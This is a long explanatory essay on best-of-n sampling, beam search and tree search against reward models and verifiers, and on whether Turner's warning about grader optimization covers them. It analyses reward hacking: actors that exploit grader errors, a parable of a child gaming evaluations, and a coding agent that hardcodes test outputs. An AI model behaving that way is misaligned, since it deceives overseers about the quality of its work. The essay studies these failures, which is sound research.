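# Best-of-n sampling and search against reward models as tests of the warning about grader optimization

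## How a system chooses among answers by score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. The system puts the same question to the model n times, scores every answer, and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search and tree search also choose by score, but they score unfinished answers too, so the system can concentrate on the most promising beginnings. Engineers use these methods most heavily in mathematics and programming, where a batch of attempts often contains a good answer even though a single attempt often fails.

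The methods also bear on a dispute in AI safety. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner warned against grader optimization, his term for building an agent whose main aim is a high score from some grader. Such an agent, he argued, will seek out the grader's errors along with its good judgements. A grader is anything that scores a candidate answer or plan, such as a person, a neural network or a set of software tests. The proposer is the model that writes the candidates. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use much the same division and point out that a designer can improve either what the proposer writes or how the system picks from it.

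### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a response is. It is usually trained on human comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, so training pushes the reward model to score it above the first.

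The standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with another score. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To build the network, engineers commonly take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

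A verifier has the narrower job of judging whether a candidate is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one on outcomes alone. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. These labels take little effort to produce, but some of them are wrong. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 6. A solution that added 4 and 2 would also arrive at 6 and be marked right, which would make it a false positive, meaning a wrong candidate that a grader accepts.

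A process reward model scores every step of a solution. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), each marking a single step as positive, negative or neutral. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct, so one bad step gives the solution a low score, as it should in mathematics. For example, three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give a score of 0.84, but if the middle step falls to 0.20, the score falls to 0.19.

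Human labels on that scale are expensive, and Snell and colleagues did without them. They had the proposer finish the solution many times from each step and used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to the right answer. The score therefore forecasts whether this particular proposer will reach the right answer, which it can do even from a bad step, by luck or by a later correction. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a grader that forecasts the final result an outcome value model, and define a process reward model as one that predicts whether the step itself is correct.

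Some verifiers involve no learning. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every inference in a proof. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) passes its proofs to Comparator, a tool that confirms that the submitted theorem is the one originally posed, restricts the axioms a proof may use, and runs the kernel. The system still needs a reviewing model to catch attempts based on a misunderstanding of the problem, because the kernel shows only that the theorem as written has a proof.

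### Best-of-n sampling in three steps

The procedure is short:

1. Draw n complete responses from the proposer, each independent of the others.
2. Score each response with the grader.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose a system samples four solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies, and a verifier scores them (the scores here are invented). Two solutions correctly reach 6 and score 0.70 and 0.65. A third counts one dozen cookies per batch instead of two, reaches 3, and scores 0.30. The last stops at 96 without dividing and scores 0.10. Best-of-n returns the first solution, which is correct. If the verifier had overrated the third solution at 0.80, best-of-n would have returned 3, even though half the candidates were correct.

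Snell and colleagues used a variant that softens this by adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picking the answer with the largest total. In the second case, the answer 6 would win with a total of 1.35, against 0.80 for the answer 3. The variant needs answers that a program can match with one another, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

### Beam search and tree search

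Best-of-n completes every attempt, including those that go wrong in the first line, while step-level beam search drops low-scoring attempts early. In the version that Yu and colleagues define, the proposer writes K candidate first steps, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring ones. The proposer then writes K/b continuations for each, which brings the number of candidates back to K, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

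With K = 4 and b = 2, the four opening steps for Beth's problem might be "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" (0.90), "4 × 24 = 96 cookies" (0.92), "4 dozen cookies" (0.40) and "16 ÷ 4 = 4 people per batch" (0.20). The search keeps the first two and generates two continuations of each. It permanently discards the other two, which saves computation, but if the verifier underrates a sound opening, the search loses every solution that would have followed from it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as the special case of beam search with a depth of one and a width of n, where a single round of scoring is applied to whole answers.

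The gains from choosing answers by score can be large. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model that searched with a process reward model came close to the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems.

In tree search, a system arranges partial solutions as points on a branching tree and chooses which branch to extend next. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tree of Thoughts* on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one branch starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Another branch starts with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, a dead end. The language model GPT-4 proposed the moves and rated each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system kept the five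 best positions at each level and solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in one pass.

That breadth-first version amounts to a beam search. Yao and colleagues also describe a depth-first version, which follows the most promising branch until its rating drops below a threshold, then backs up to try another. Snell and colleagues use another design, lookahead search, in which the proposer writes a few steps beyond the current one, and the score at the end of those steps decides whether the current step is kept. They describe this as a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind game-playing programs. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also belongs to that family. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that each point in its tree is a proof state, each branch is a tactic (a command that transforms the state),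 and a value network estimates how hard it will be to finish the proof from each new state.

### The proxy score and the true score

All of these methods select answers by a proxy score, the number the grader gives. The designers want a high true score, the real quality of the answer. Liu and colleagues write the true score as the proxy plus an error term, which usually cannot be observed. If the designers had a practical and faithful measure of quality, they would select on that instead. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and people often disagree.

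When mathematics problems have an answer key, researchers can use it to find something close to the true score. Lightman and colleagues rated their reward models by the share of selected solutions whose final answer matched the key. Open-ended requests have no key, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, used the proxies to select responses, and then checked the gold scores of those responses. This let them run best-of-n with n as high as 60,000, far beyond what paid human labelling would allow, and look for overoptimization, the point past which further selection on the proxy lowers the true score.

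The gold model, which stands in for human judges, is itself a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies. The results would therefore never reveal an error that all of these models make but people do not.

A system that competed at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad ran into a shared error of this kind. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, had three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model write 384 proofs per problem in the first round. Two of the versions scored every proof, and later rounds revised the best ones. All three versions then graded each finalist 16 times, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average grade. The internal scores during the contest implied a total of about 32 points out of 42, and a separate jury of models, run afterwards as a check, also gave about 32. The official graders gave 30, one point above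 the gold-medal cutoff. The whole difference came from two problems, where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

Developers can also add selection by score to a model they already run, using off-the-shelf software such as Red Hat's its_hub (2026), an open-source toolkit that supports best-of-n and beam search. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) describes best-of-n as a common method and notes that a larger n can amplify errors in the scores.

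### How far selection moves the output

To compare light selection with heavy selection, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the selected answers have moved from what the proposer would normally write. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the system returns it after selection divided by the probability that the proposer writes it in a single try. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

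For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the share of the proposer's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below some level t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor is the formula above.

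| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The growth is slow. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times the work and adds about 4 nats.

Many papers had stated the formula as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound in general, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most raise the probability of the good output from one half to nearly 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 1.8 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. It is close to exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, or more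 precisely when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Responses of several hundred words usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

### Selection and training

Best-of-n, beam search and tree search can all leave the proposer's weights unchanged, so the system has to sample and score again for each new question. In reinforcement learning, the proposer writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the proposer's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, to keep the proposer from drifting toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

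By the rank argument, best-of-n can never make an answer more than n times as likely as it was. If the proposer gives an answer once in a million tries, best-of-n with n of 1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand. Training has no such limit, since each update starts from the already altered model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they caution against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

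Developers often combine selection by score with training. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n to pick responses for its language model Llama 2, then trained the model on the winners. AlphaProof continues its reinforcement learning while it works on a hard problem. In such systems, a grader's error on one question can affect answers to later ones, because training builds the error into the proposer.

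## The warning against grader optimization and whether best-of-n falls under it

Turner set out his warning in two essays in 2022. He wrote the first with Garrett Baker, and the second after asking several readers what they had understood and concluding that many had missed the point. Both essays are about future AI agents that make and carry out plans, which is very different from sampling 16 answers to a mathematics problem. Whether the warning covers best-of-n depends on the details of Turner's definition, which he revised as critics questioned him.

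### The actor and the grader

The essays begin with a design that Turner saw in many proposals for safe AI, in which one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. His running example is an AI that should make as many diamonds as possible. The designers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would yield, then train an actor to propose the plans that the grader rates highest.

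Alignment researchers often divide such a project in two. Outer alignment here means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means getting the actor to pursue high grades in earnest. Turner argues that success at inner alignment is what causes the trouble:

1. If the training works, the actor cares about the grader's output and nothing else. Diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting a high output.
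2. The grader misjudges some plans. Turner does not expect anyone to build a grader that scores every possible plan correctly.
3. Some of those misjudged plans score higher than any honest plan for making diamonds.
4. An actor that is good enough at searching will find them and prefer them.

A more capable actor therefore does more damage. Turner claims that this design gives the actor an ongoing reason to look for adversarial inputs, which are inputs crafted to make a model err.

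He makes a similar case against brute-force planning, in which an agent applies a fixed formula to every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest result (the "argmax"). Taking the maximum over all plans is enough to find the formula's worst errors, even if no part of the agent wants to deceive anyone. Suppose the formula counts the diamonds that a model predicts will exist in 100 years. The winning plan might produce many diamonds that last only briefly around that date, or exploit a flaw in the model's predictions and produce none.

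Turner thinks more careful grading does not help. He imagines a panel of people, with powerful assistance, who study each plan for 5,000 years before scoring it. He argues that, among all possible plans, some sequence of actions would impair the panel's thinking and make them return an enormous score. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, then return an error if he still could not judge a plan safely. Turner replied that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would fail.

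Simplifying the goal also makes little difference. Human values are complicated, but Turner could not see how to write a safe grader even for petting a dog or planting flowers, if a superintelligent actor were searching through real-world plans for a high score. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design and would go away under a different design.

His other main objection rests on the non-adversarial principle, a rule from earlier writing on AI safety that nobody should build a computation that is trying to hurt them. The usual illustration is that a sensible engineer would not build a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it. In the actor-grader design, the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries to detect the tricks. Even if the grader always won, the designers would have spent resources on both sides of the contest.

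### The child who wants good evaluations and the child who wants to work hard

Turner's best-known illustration is a parable about a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can change him in one of two ways, both admittedly unrealistic. She can make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

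At first the two behave alike. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate each plan for hard work and good behaviour, then carries out the plan with the highest total. While he is less clever than his mother, the plans with the highest totals involve studying. Then he starts to notice patterns in her judgement. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that put him near the teacher get slightly better ratings than they deserve, and he begins to spend time there at the expense of his work. When he is cleverer still, he works out her whole evaluation procedure. He finds that a plan to write certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million, where a good plan gets 8 or 9.

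Value-child also makes plans and judges them. In the second essay, on his first morning at school, his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that he will daydream in math class if he stays, so he looks for an excuse to leave and starts asking about a homework problem. He comes up with a plan for working hard because he cares about working hard. The plan's good rating is a side effect, and he never tries to find the plan he would rate most highly.

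Value-child can still fool himself. One reader imagined him picking up some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and dying after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error in evaluation. He maintained only that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, does not look for such errors.

Some readers took this for an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Turner thought the label hid a difference between two kinds of error. He asked readers to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. If both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds, but he expected that an AI that cared about evaluations of diamonds would make none. On this view, a small error in what an agent values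 may do little harm, while an agent that values the evaluation has the wrong kind of goal altogether.

### What the warning exempts

Several critics took Turner to be against any system that contains a grader. One argued that his real objection was to simple, unchanging graders that have to evaluate an enormous range of plans. After talking with this critic, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for much of the disagreement, and in December 2022 he added a clarification to the first essay. He uses "grader optimization" to mean that the grader's output is "the main / only quantity" the actor optimizes.

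His example of someone exempt from the warning is a person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. This person scores his options and takes the maximum, but his goal is to have fun. If his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would be a grader optimizer, and he would accept a plan that only tricked him into expecting a good time.

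Turner's warning also doesn't apply to grading during training, because it is about how the trained agent makes its decisions. When developers watch an agent and give it a point each time it touches a diamond, the points reshape the agent's habits, but the agent need not come to care about points.

The warning also applies to agents that never break into the machine that computes their score. The grader might be a hypothetical standard, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. An actor could still search for plans that would have fooled him.

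Two further exemptions depend on the range of options. A reader pointed out that a grader could give 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way and 0 for everything else, and that maximizing this score would be perfectly safe. Turner agreed. A grader that only recognizes a list of approved plans has no judgement to exploit. He said he was concerned with agents that must find a plan that does what the designers wanted but that the designers could not have specified themselves.

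The remaining exemption is for agents with very few possible actions. It came up with regard to approval-directed agents, a proposed design where the AI estimates how a human overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Turner counts such agents as grader optimizers, but he expects little trouble from adversarial inputs when the agent has only a handful of actions. If an action can be anything that fits in three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find actions that seriously mislead the overseer.

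### How best-of-n compares

Turner nearly describes best-of-n when he introduces the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-scored option to be overrated. He writes that if someone considers n options and picks the one with the highest evaluation, a larger n means harder selection for upward errors. He also told a reader who was struggling with his definition that a grader optimizer has a high grader output as its final end, either because it wants one or "de facto, via argmax". Best-of-n resembles the second case because it takes the maximum without wanting anything.

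The table sets best-of-n with a learned reward model against each of Turner's criteria.

| Criterion | Best-of-n with a reward model | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| A single score decides | The system returns the top-scoring response and ignores everything else about it | Yes |
| The grader acts on decisions, not on training | Scoring happens when a user asks a question, and the proposer's weights stay fixed | Yes |
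| There are very many possible options | Responses can run to several paragraphs, though some questions need only a yes or no | Usually |
| The designers could not list the good options beforehand | True of essays, advice and most code, false when the system has an answer key | Usually |
| The options are plans for acting in the world | Most are texts for someone to read | Sometimes |
| The actor aims at a high score | The proposer writes without reference to the grader | No |
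| The search covers all possible plans | The system looks at n samples | No |

The exemption for the person with five plans seems not to cover basic best-of-n, although he too scores a few options and takes the best. He has a reason to distrust his own scores, and would drop the winning plan if he realized that he had overrated it because he was in an odd mood. A basic best-of-n system has no second standard for checking the scores, so if the reward model gives a bad response the highest score, the user gets that response.

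The small-number exemption does not help much either, because it concerns how many options exist, and best-of-n draws its n samples from an enormous set. Turner's example of a dangerously rich set was three-paragraph texts, and a chatbot's answer is often that long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^1,410 possible texts that are 300 words or fragments long. Almost all of them are gibberish, but a reward model would score every one, and nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of those scores.

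The main protection against exploiting the verifier is the language model that proposes the samples. It writes the kind of text that its training made probable, whichever verifier will score it. Given the problem about Beth's cookies, it writes arithmetic, some right and some wrong. It hardly ever writes the gibberish that might get an absurdly high score.

In a related online exchange, one participant offered a bet about sampling 10,000 images from a face generator and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. The participant expected all five to be real pictures of faces. Some patterns of noise would surely score higher than any face, but the generator does not produce them. The person who replied agreed. This was a thought experiment, and it covers only classifier errors on images that the generator would almost never produce.

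Another commenter made a similar contrast with text. Sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from a language model will probably produce something readable. The commenter expected that searching all possible texts of that length for the best-scoring one would produce the word "good" repeated 600 times. Best-of-n is plain sampling when n = 1 and moves toward exhaustive search as n increases, although it remains very far from it at any practical n.

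The proposer gives more protection when the grader's errors are rarer among the texts the proposer ordinarily writes. If one response in 100 contains a mistake that the grader scores above every correct answer, the chance that n samples include at least one such response is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for n = 4, 63% for n = 100, and over 99.9% for n = 1,000. If the proposer writes such a response only once in a billion tries, even 60,000 samples have only about a 0.006% chance of including one. So best-of-n readily finds a grader's common mistakes but almost never finds the exotic ones in Turner's parable.

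A defender of approval-directed agents conceded much the same about those systems. This person wrote that the overseer should be smarter than the process generating the actions, and that even a dumb generator will produce actions the overseer misjudges if the search goes on long enough.

Turner defines grading in terms of whatever options the system chooses among, so the definition covers texts as well as plans, and a text can mislead a reader as a plan can. Texts and plans differ in how much room there is for error and how much harm follows. Turner suggested that it would be far harder to find a position in the video game Dota 2 that manipulates a human judge's emotions than a real-world situation that does, because much more can happen in the real world. By the same reasoning, a solution to an algebra problem gives the proposer fewer ways to mislead a grader than a page of personal advice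 does. A text that is a program someone will run, or a list of instructions for a robot, is a plan in the full sense.

### How closely different systems fit the definition

Of the systems that choose by score, best-of-n with an unmodified language model fits the warning most loosely. The model generates its samples without any input from the grader, and all the maximization happens in a line of code that compares n numbers. Engineers can replace the reward model without changing anything the language model writes. Turner argued that a real agent's ways of generating and judging plans develop together, so it is a mistake to think of them as parts that can be swapped out separately. In best-of-n they can be, so some of what he says about how a grader optimizer thinks does not apply to it.

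Beam search and tree search come closer to what the warning describes, because scores affect what the proposer writes next. If the grader overrates a flawed opening, the search keeps that opening and builds the later steps on it. The proposer still has no information about the grader, but it ends up producing text that it would rarely have produced without the search.

Suppose a simplified beam search samples four candidates for each step, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues for ten steps. Selection can make each step at most four times as likely, so a complete solution can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Best-of-n with n = 4 also writes 40 steps in total but can make a solution at most four times as likely. The search reaches its limit only if the grader scores the same path highest at every step, but it can still find much rarer grader errors than best-of-n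 for the same amount of writing.

Tree search in a small, well-defined domain comes closer to the brute-force planner in Turner's essay. When the moves are few enough for a program to list, the search can examine every sequence up to some depth, including those a proposer would be unlikely to suggest. A program that plays a board game by scoring every position four moves ahead is taking the maximum over all plans of that length. The game is safe because so little can happen in it, and Turner's exemption for small sets of actions covers this case.

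The warning applies literally to a proposer that reasons about its grader. A coding agent that can read the test suite might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. A model that sees its scores and revises its answer many times can learn which answers the grader scores highly. Defenders of graders often argue that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. Turner replies that this stops being true once the generator knows how the judge works and tailors plans to it. An unmodified language model does not do that, so his reply does not count against plain best-of-n.

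A proposer trained on best-of-n winners falls between these cases. It may have learned some of the grader's errors without knowing that a grader exists. Turner thought that training history mattered a good deal here. He expected an agent rewarded for raising a diamond grader's output to come up with plans such as studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for making diamonds might occasionally find a plan that fooled its own judgement, but its training would not have taught it to look for one.

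### Why reinforcement learning is a less literal case

Reinforcement learning on a reward model uses that model as a grader during training. Afterward, the trained model answers questions without the grader, unless the developers add best-of-n sampling. By Turner's definition, the grader has shaped the agent, but the agent need not be optimizing for the grader.

One participant in the debate gave the example of an agent that learns to do a backflip from human ratings of its attempts. The agent could learn a procedure for doing backflips, or one for tracking what the raters like and giving them more of it. It would be a grader optimizer only in the second case, though the two cases might look identical for a long time.

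A recent training method shows how grading can be useful in cases the warning exempts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks where experts can judge quality well but have time to judge only a few outputs. They train a model against a proxy reward, stop at the point of overoptimization, collect new expert judgements, and update the proxy before continuing. The procedure is built on the assumption that the proxy will fail under enough optimization pressure. Turner's warning depends on whether the trained model cares about its score, and the procedure does not settle that question.

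Turner drew the same distinction in a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He wrote that demanding a robust grader gives an inner-aligned AI an incentive to search for errors that make the grade too high. But he thought it was easy to describe ways of training an AI that would not need a robust grader.

Turner also disputed the idea that training is one big maximization. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had suggested that a random choice among the very best settings of the weights is a decent first approximation to what training does. Turner replied with the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can give the small model a lower training error than direct training does. If direct training found the best possible weights, distillation could not lower the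 error further.

Reinforcement learning fits the letter of Turner's definition less closely than best-of-n does, but it can do more to expose a reward model's errors. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the original proposer, and reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization under both methods. When a model trained with reinforcement learning starts producing responses that the reward model overrates, this shows that the reward model had errors that training could reach, but not that the trained model was looking for them.

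### The dispute over the definition

Shah pressed Turner on whether the definition could be made precise, using an example from Turner's own companion essay. Turner had sketched code for an agent that values diamonds and is supposed to avoid grader optimization. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It samples five possible changes to the plan, predicts their consequences, accepts a change if the predicted result has more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Shah saw no reason to exempt this agent because, as far as he could tell, it sampled changes only to get a higher number from the part of the program that evaluates diamonds.

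Turner answered with a comparison to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces a measure of error, but the process as a whole behaves quite differently from a search for the lowest possible error. He argued that an agent can similarly use a score to improve its plan without being devoted to the score.

But he acknowledged that this was not a definition. He said he had relied on examples partly because he was still "somewhat confused about the exact grader/non-grader-optimizer distinction". He tried several formulations but did not think any of them was sufficient. In one, a grader optimizer plans around how the grader would evaluate an outcome, while other agents use the grader only to rate a plan higher or lower.

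Shah proposed two definitions of his own. Under the first, a grader optimizer is a system whose grader itself approves of the search for plans that trick it. Turner rejected this. Under the second, a grader optimizer is a planner that explicitly models its grader and thinks about how to fool it. Shah saw a problem with this one too, because Turner also expected agents with good values to understand their own judgement so that they could protect it. Shah said a working definition had to include approval-directed agents and similar proposals, exclude Turner's diamond agent, and give a reason to expect disaster only from the systems it included. By the end of the exchange, he still had no concept that met these requirements.

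The difficulty applies to best-of-n because Turner's diamond agent works in much the same way. The agent repeatedly samples five options from a generator and uses a score to choose among them, as a step-level search does. If the agent is exempt from the warning, the reason cannot be that it avoids selecting by score. Turner's reason was that its generator had learned from making diamonds and not from getting high scores from a grader. A pretrained language model did not learn from getting high scores from a reward model either, so best-of-n with an unmodified proposer is exempt by that criterion, but it is not exempt by the "de facto, via argmax" criterion. Turner gave both criteria and did not say which takes precedence when they conflict.

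Wei Dai raised a broader doubt about Turner's claim that a sensible agent never considers large parts of the space of plans. He asked whether such an agent still maximizes over the remaining plans, and so still risks being fooled by one of them. People do this constantly, he noted, and still fall for scams and invent strange ideologies.

Turner replied that "argmax" was a misleading word for what people do. He said he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind. He granted that one of them might fool him, but said the question was how large that risk is. In his view, an agent that understands its own thinking will try to keep the risk low, while a grader optimizer will try to raise it.

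Dai still objected that a highly capable AI might have to do as much searching as a whole human society does, and that societies hit on dangerous ideas fairly often. He also worried that an AI that held back from maximizing might lose to a competitor that did not. Turner thought holding back would be an advantage, because the AI would avoid the effort of defending its own judgement against the worst things an unrestricted search might find.

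Best-of-n fits neither description neatly. Its proposer supplies the kind of habits Turner had in mind, and at n = 3 the system considers about as many options as he does. But it cannot detect that a search has become risky and stop. The engineer chooses n, and at n = 10,000 the system compares 10,000 scores and returns the sample with the highest one, even if that score would look suspicious to a person.

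Other participants in the debate gave Dai's question a mathematical form. Let p(x) be the probability that a proposer writes the text x, and let U(x) be the text's score. Suppose someone looks for a new distribution q that makes the average score as high as possible, minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence of q from p. The best choice is

q(x) = p(x) · e^U(x) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this view, sampling from habit with a lean toward high scores is itself a kind of maximization, with a charge for departing from habit. One critic accepted the algebra and denied that it settled the matter. The formula picks the best distribution, and a system that then draws one text at random from that distribution is still not hunting for the single best-scoring text.

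The formula shows that a proposer's strong habit of writing ordinary answers can protect against moderate errors in the scores, but not against large enough ones. Suppose the proposer writes an ordinary answer, which scores 0, with probability 0.999, and a misleading answer that the grader overrates with probability 0.001. If the misleading answer scores 5, its probability under q rises to about 13%. If it scores 10, its probability rises to about 96%.

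## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Whether harder selection on a score helps or hurts depends mostly on the kind of errors the grader makes. The mildest kind is random error unrelated to the answer's quality. Decision analysts studied its effects well before engineers began selecting language-model answers by score.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

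The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives it as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. Among 100 equally good answers, the top score is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high, and among 1,000 it is 3.2 too high. But the winning answer is still as good as the others, so in this case the curse only makes its score misleading.

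### Why independent normal errors never lower the true score

When the answers differ in quality, we can write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true score and X is the grader's error. We assume that V and X are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent, so an answer's quality gives no information about the error in its score.

If V and X also have the same variance, they are interchangeable. A score of 4 could come from a true score of 3 and an error of 1, or equally well from the reverse, so on average each contributes half. When the variances differ, each contributes in proportion to its variance:

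E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left side is the expected true score of an answer whose proxy score is u. Best-of-n selects answers by proxy score alone, so the same fraction applies to the selected answer. With both variances equal to 1, the proxy score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true score of about 1.8. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7.

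The fraction is the same at every n, so the expected true score rises whenever the expected proxy score does. This is true even of a very poor grader. If the errors had nine times the variance of the true scores, the best of 100 samples would have, on average, a proxy score of 7.9 and a true score of only 0.8. Most of the gain in proxy score would be error, but drawing more samples would still not lower the expected true score. Gao and colleagues derived a version of this formula and noted that it cannot account for their results, in which the true score eventually fell.

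Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount each estimate by the share that is probably error. If true values and errors have equal variance, this halves every score but keeps their order, so best-of-n would return the same answer with a more accurate estimate of its value. The discount changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 after discounting, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 is worth only 0.8. An ordinary reward model outputs a score without any estimate of its reliability, though Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove a guarantee, under strong assumptions, for a rule that lowers the scores of unusual answers.

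### How a rare exploit reverses the gains

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is an exploit, a bad answer that the grader scores very highly. Its true score is −5, and its proxy score is 10, higher than any ordinary answer is likely to get. Everything else stays as before, with variances of 1.

Best-of-n returns an exploit if the n samples include one, and otherwise returns the best ordinary answer. The chance that the samples include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For n = 100, that chance is 9.5%, and the best ordinary answer has an expected true score of 1.77. The overall expected true score is therefore 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5, or about 1.1.

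| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected true score of the best ordinary answer | Expected true score overall | Expected proxy score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | −2.3 | 8.0 |

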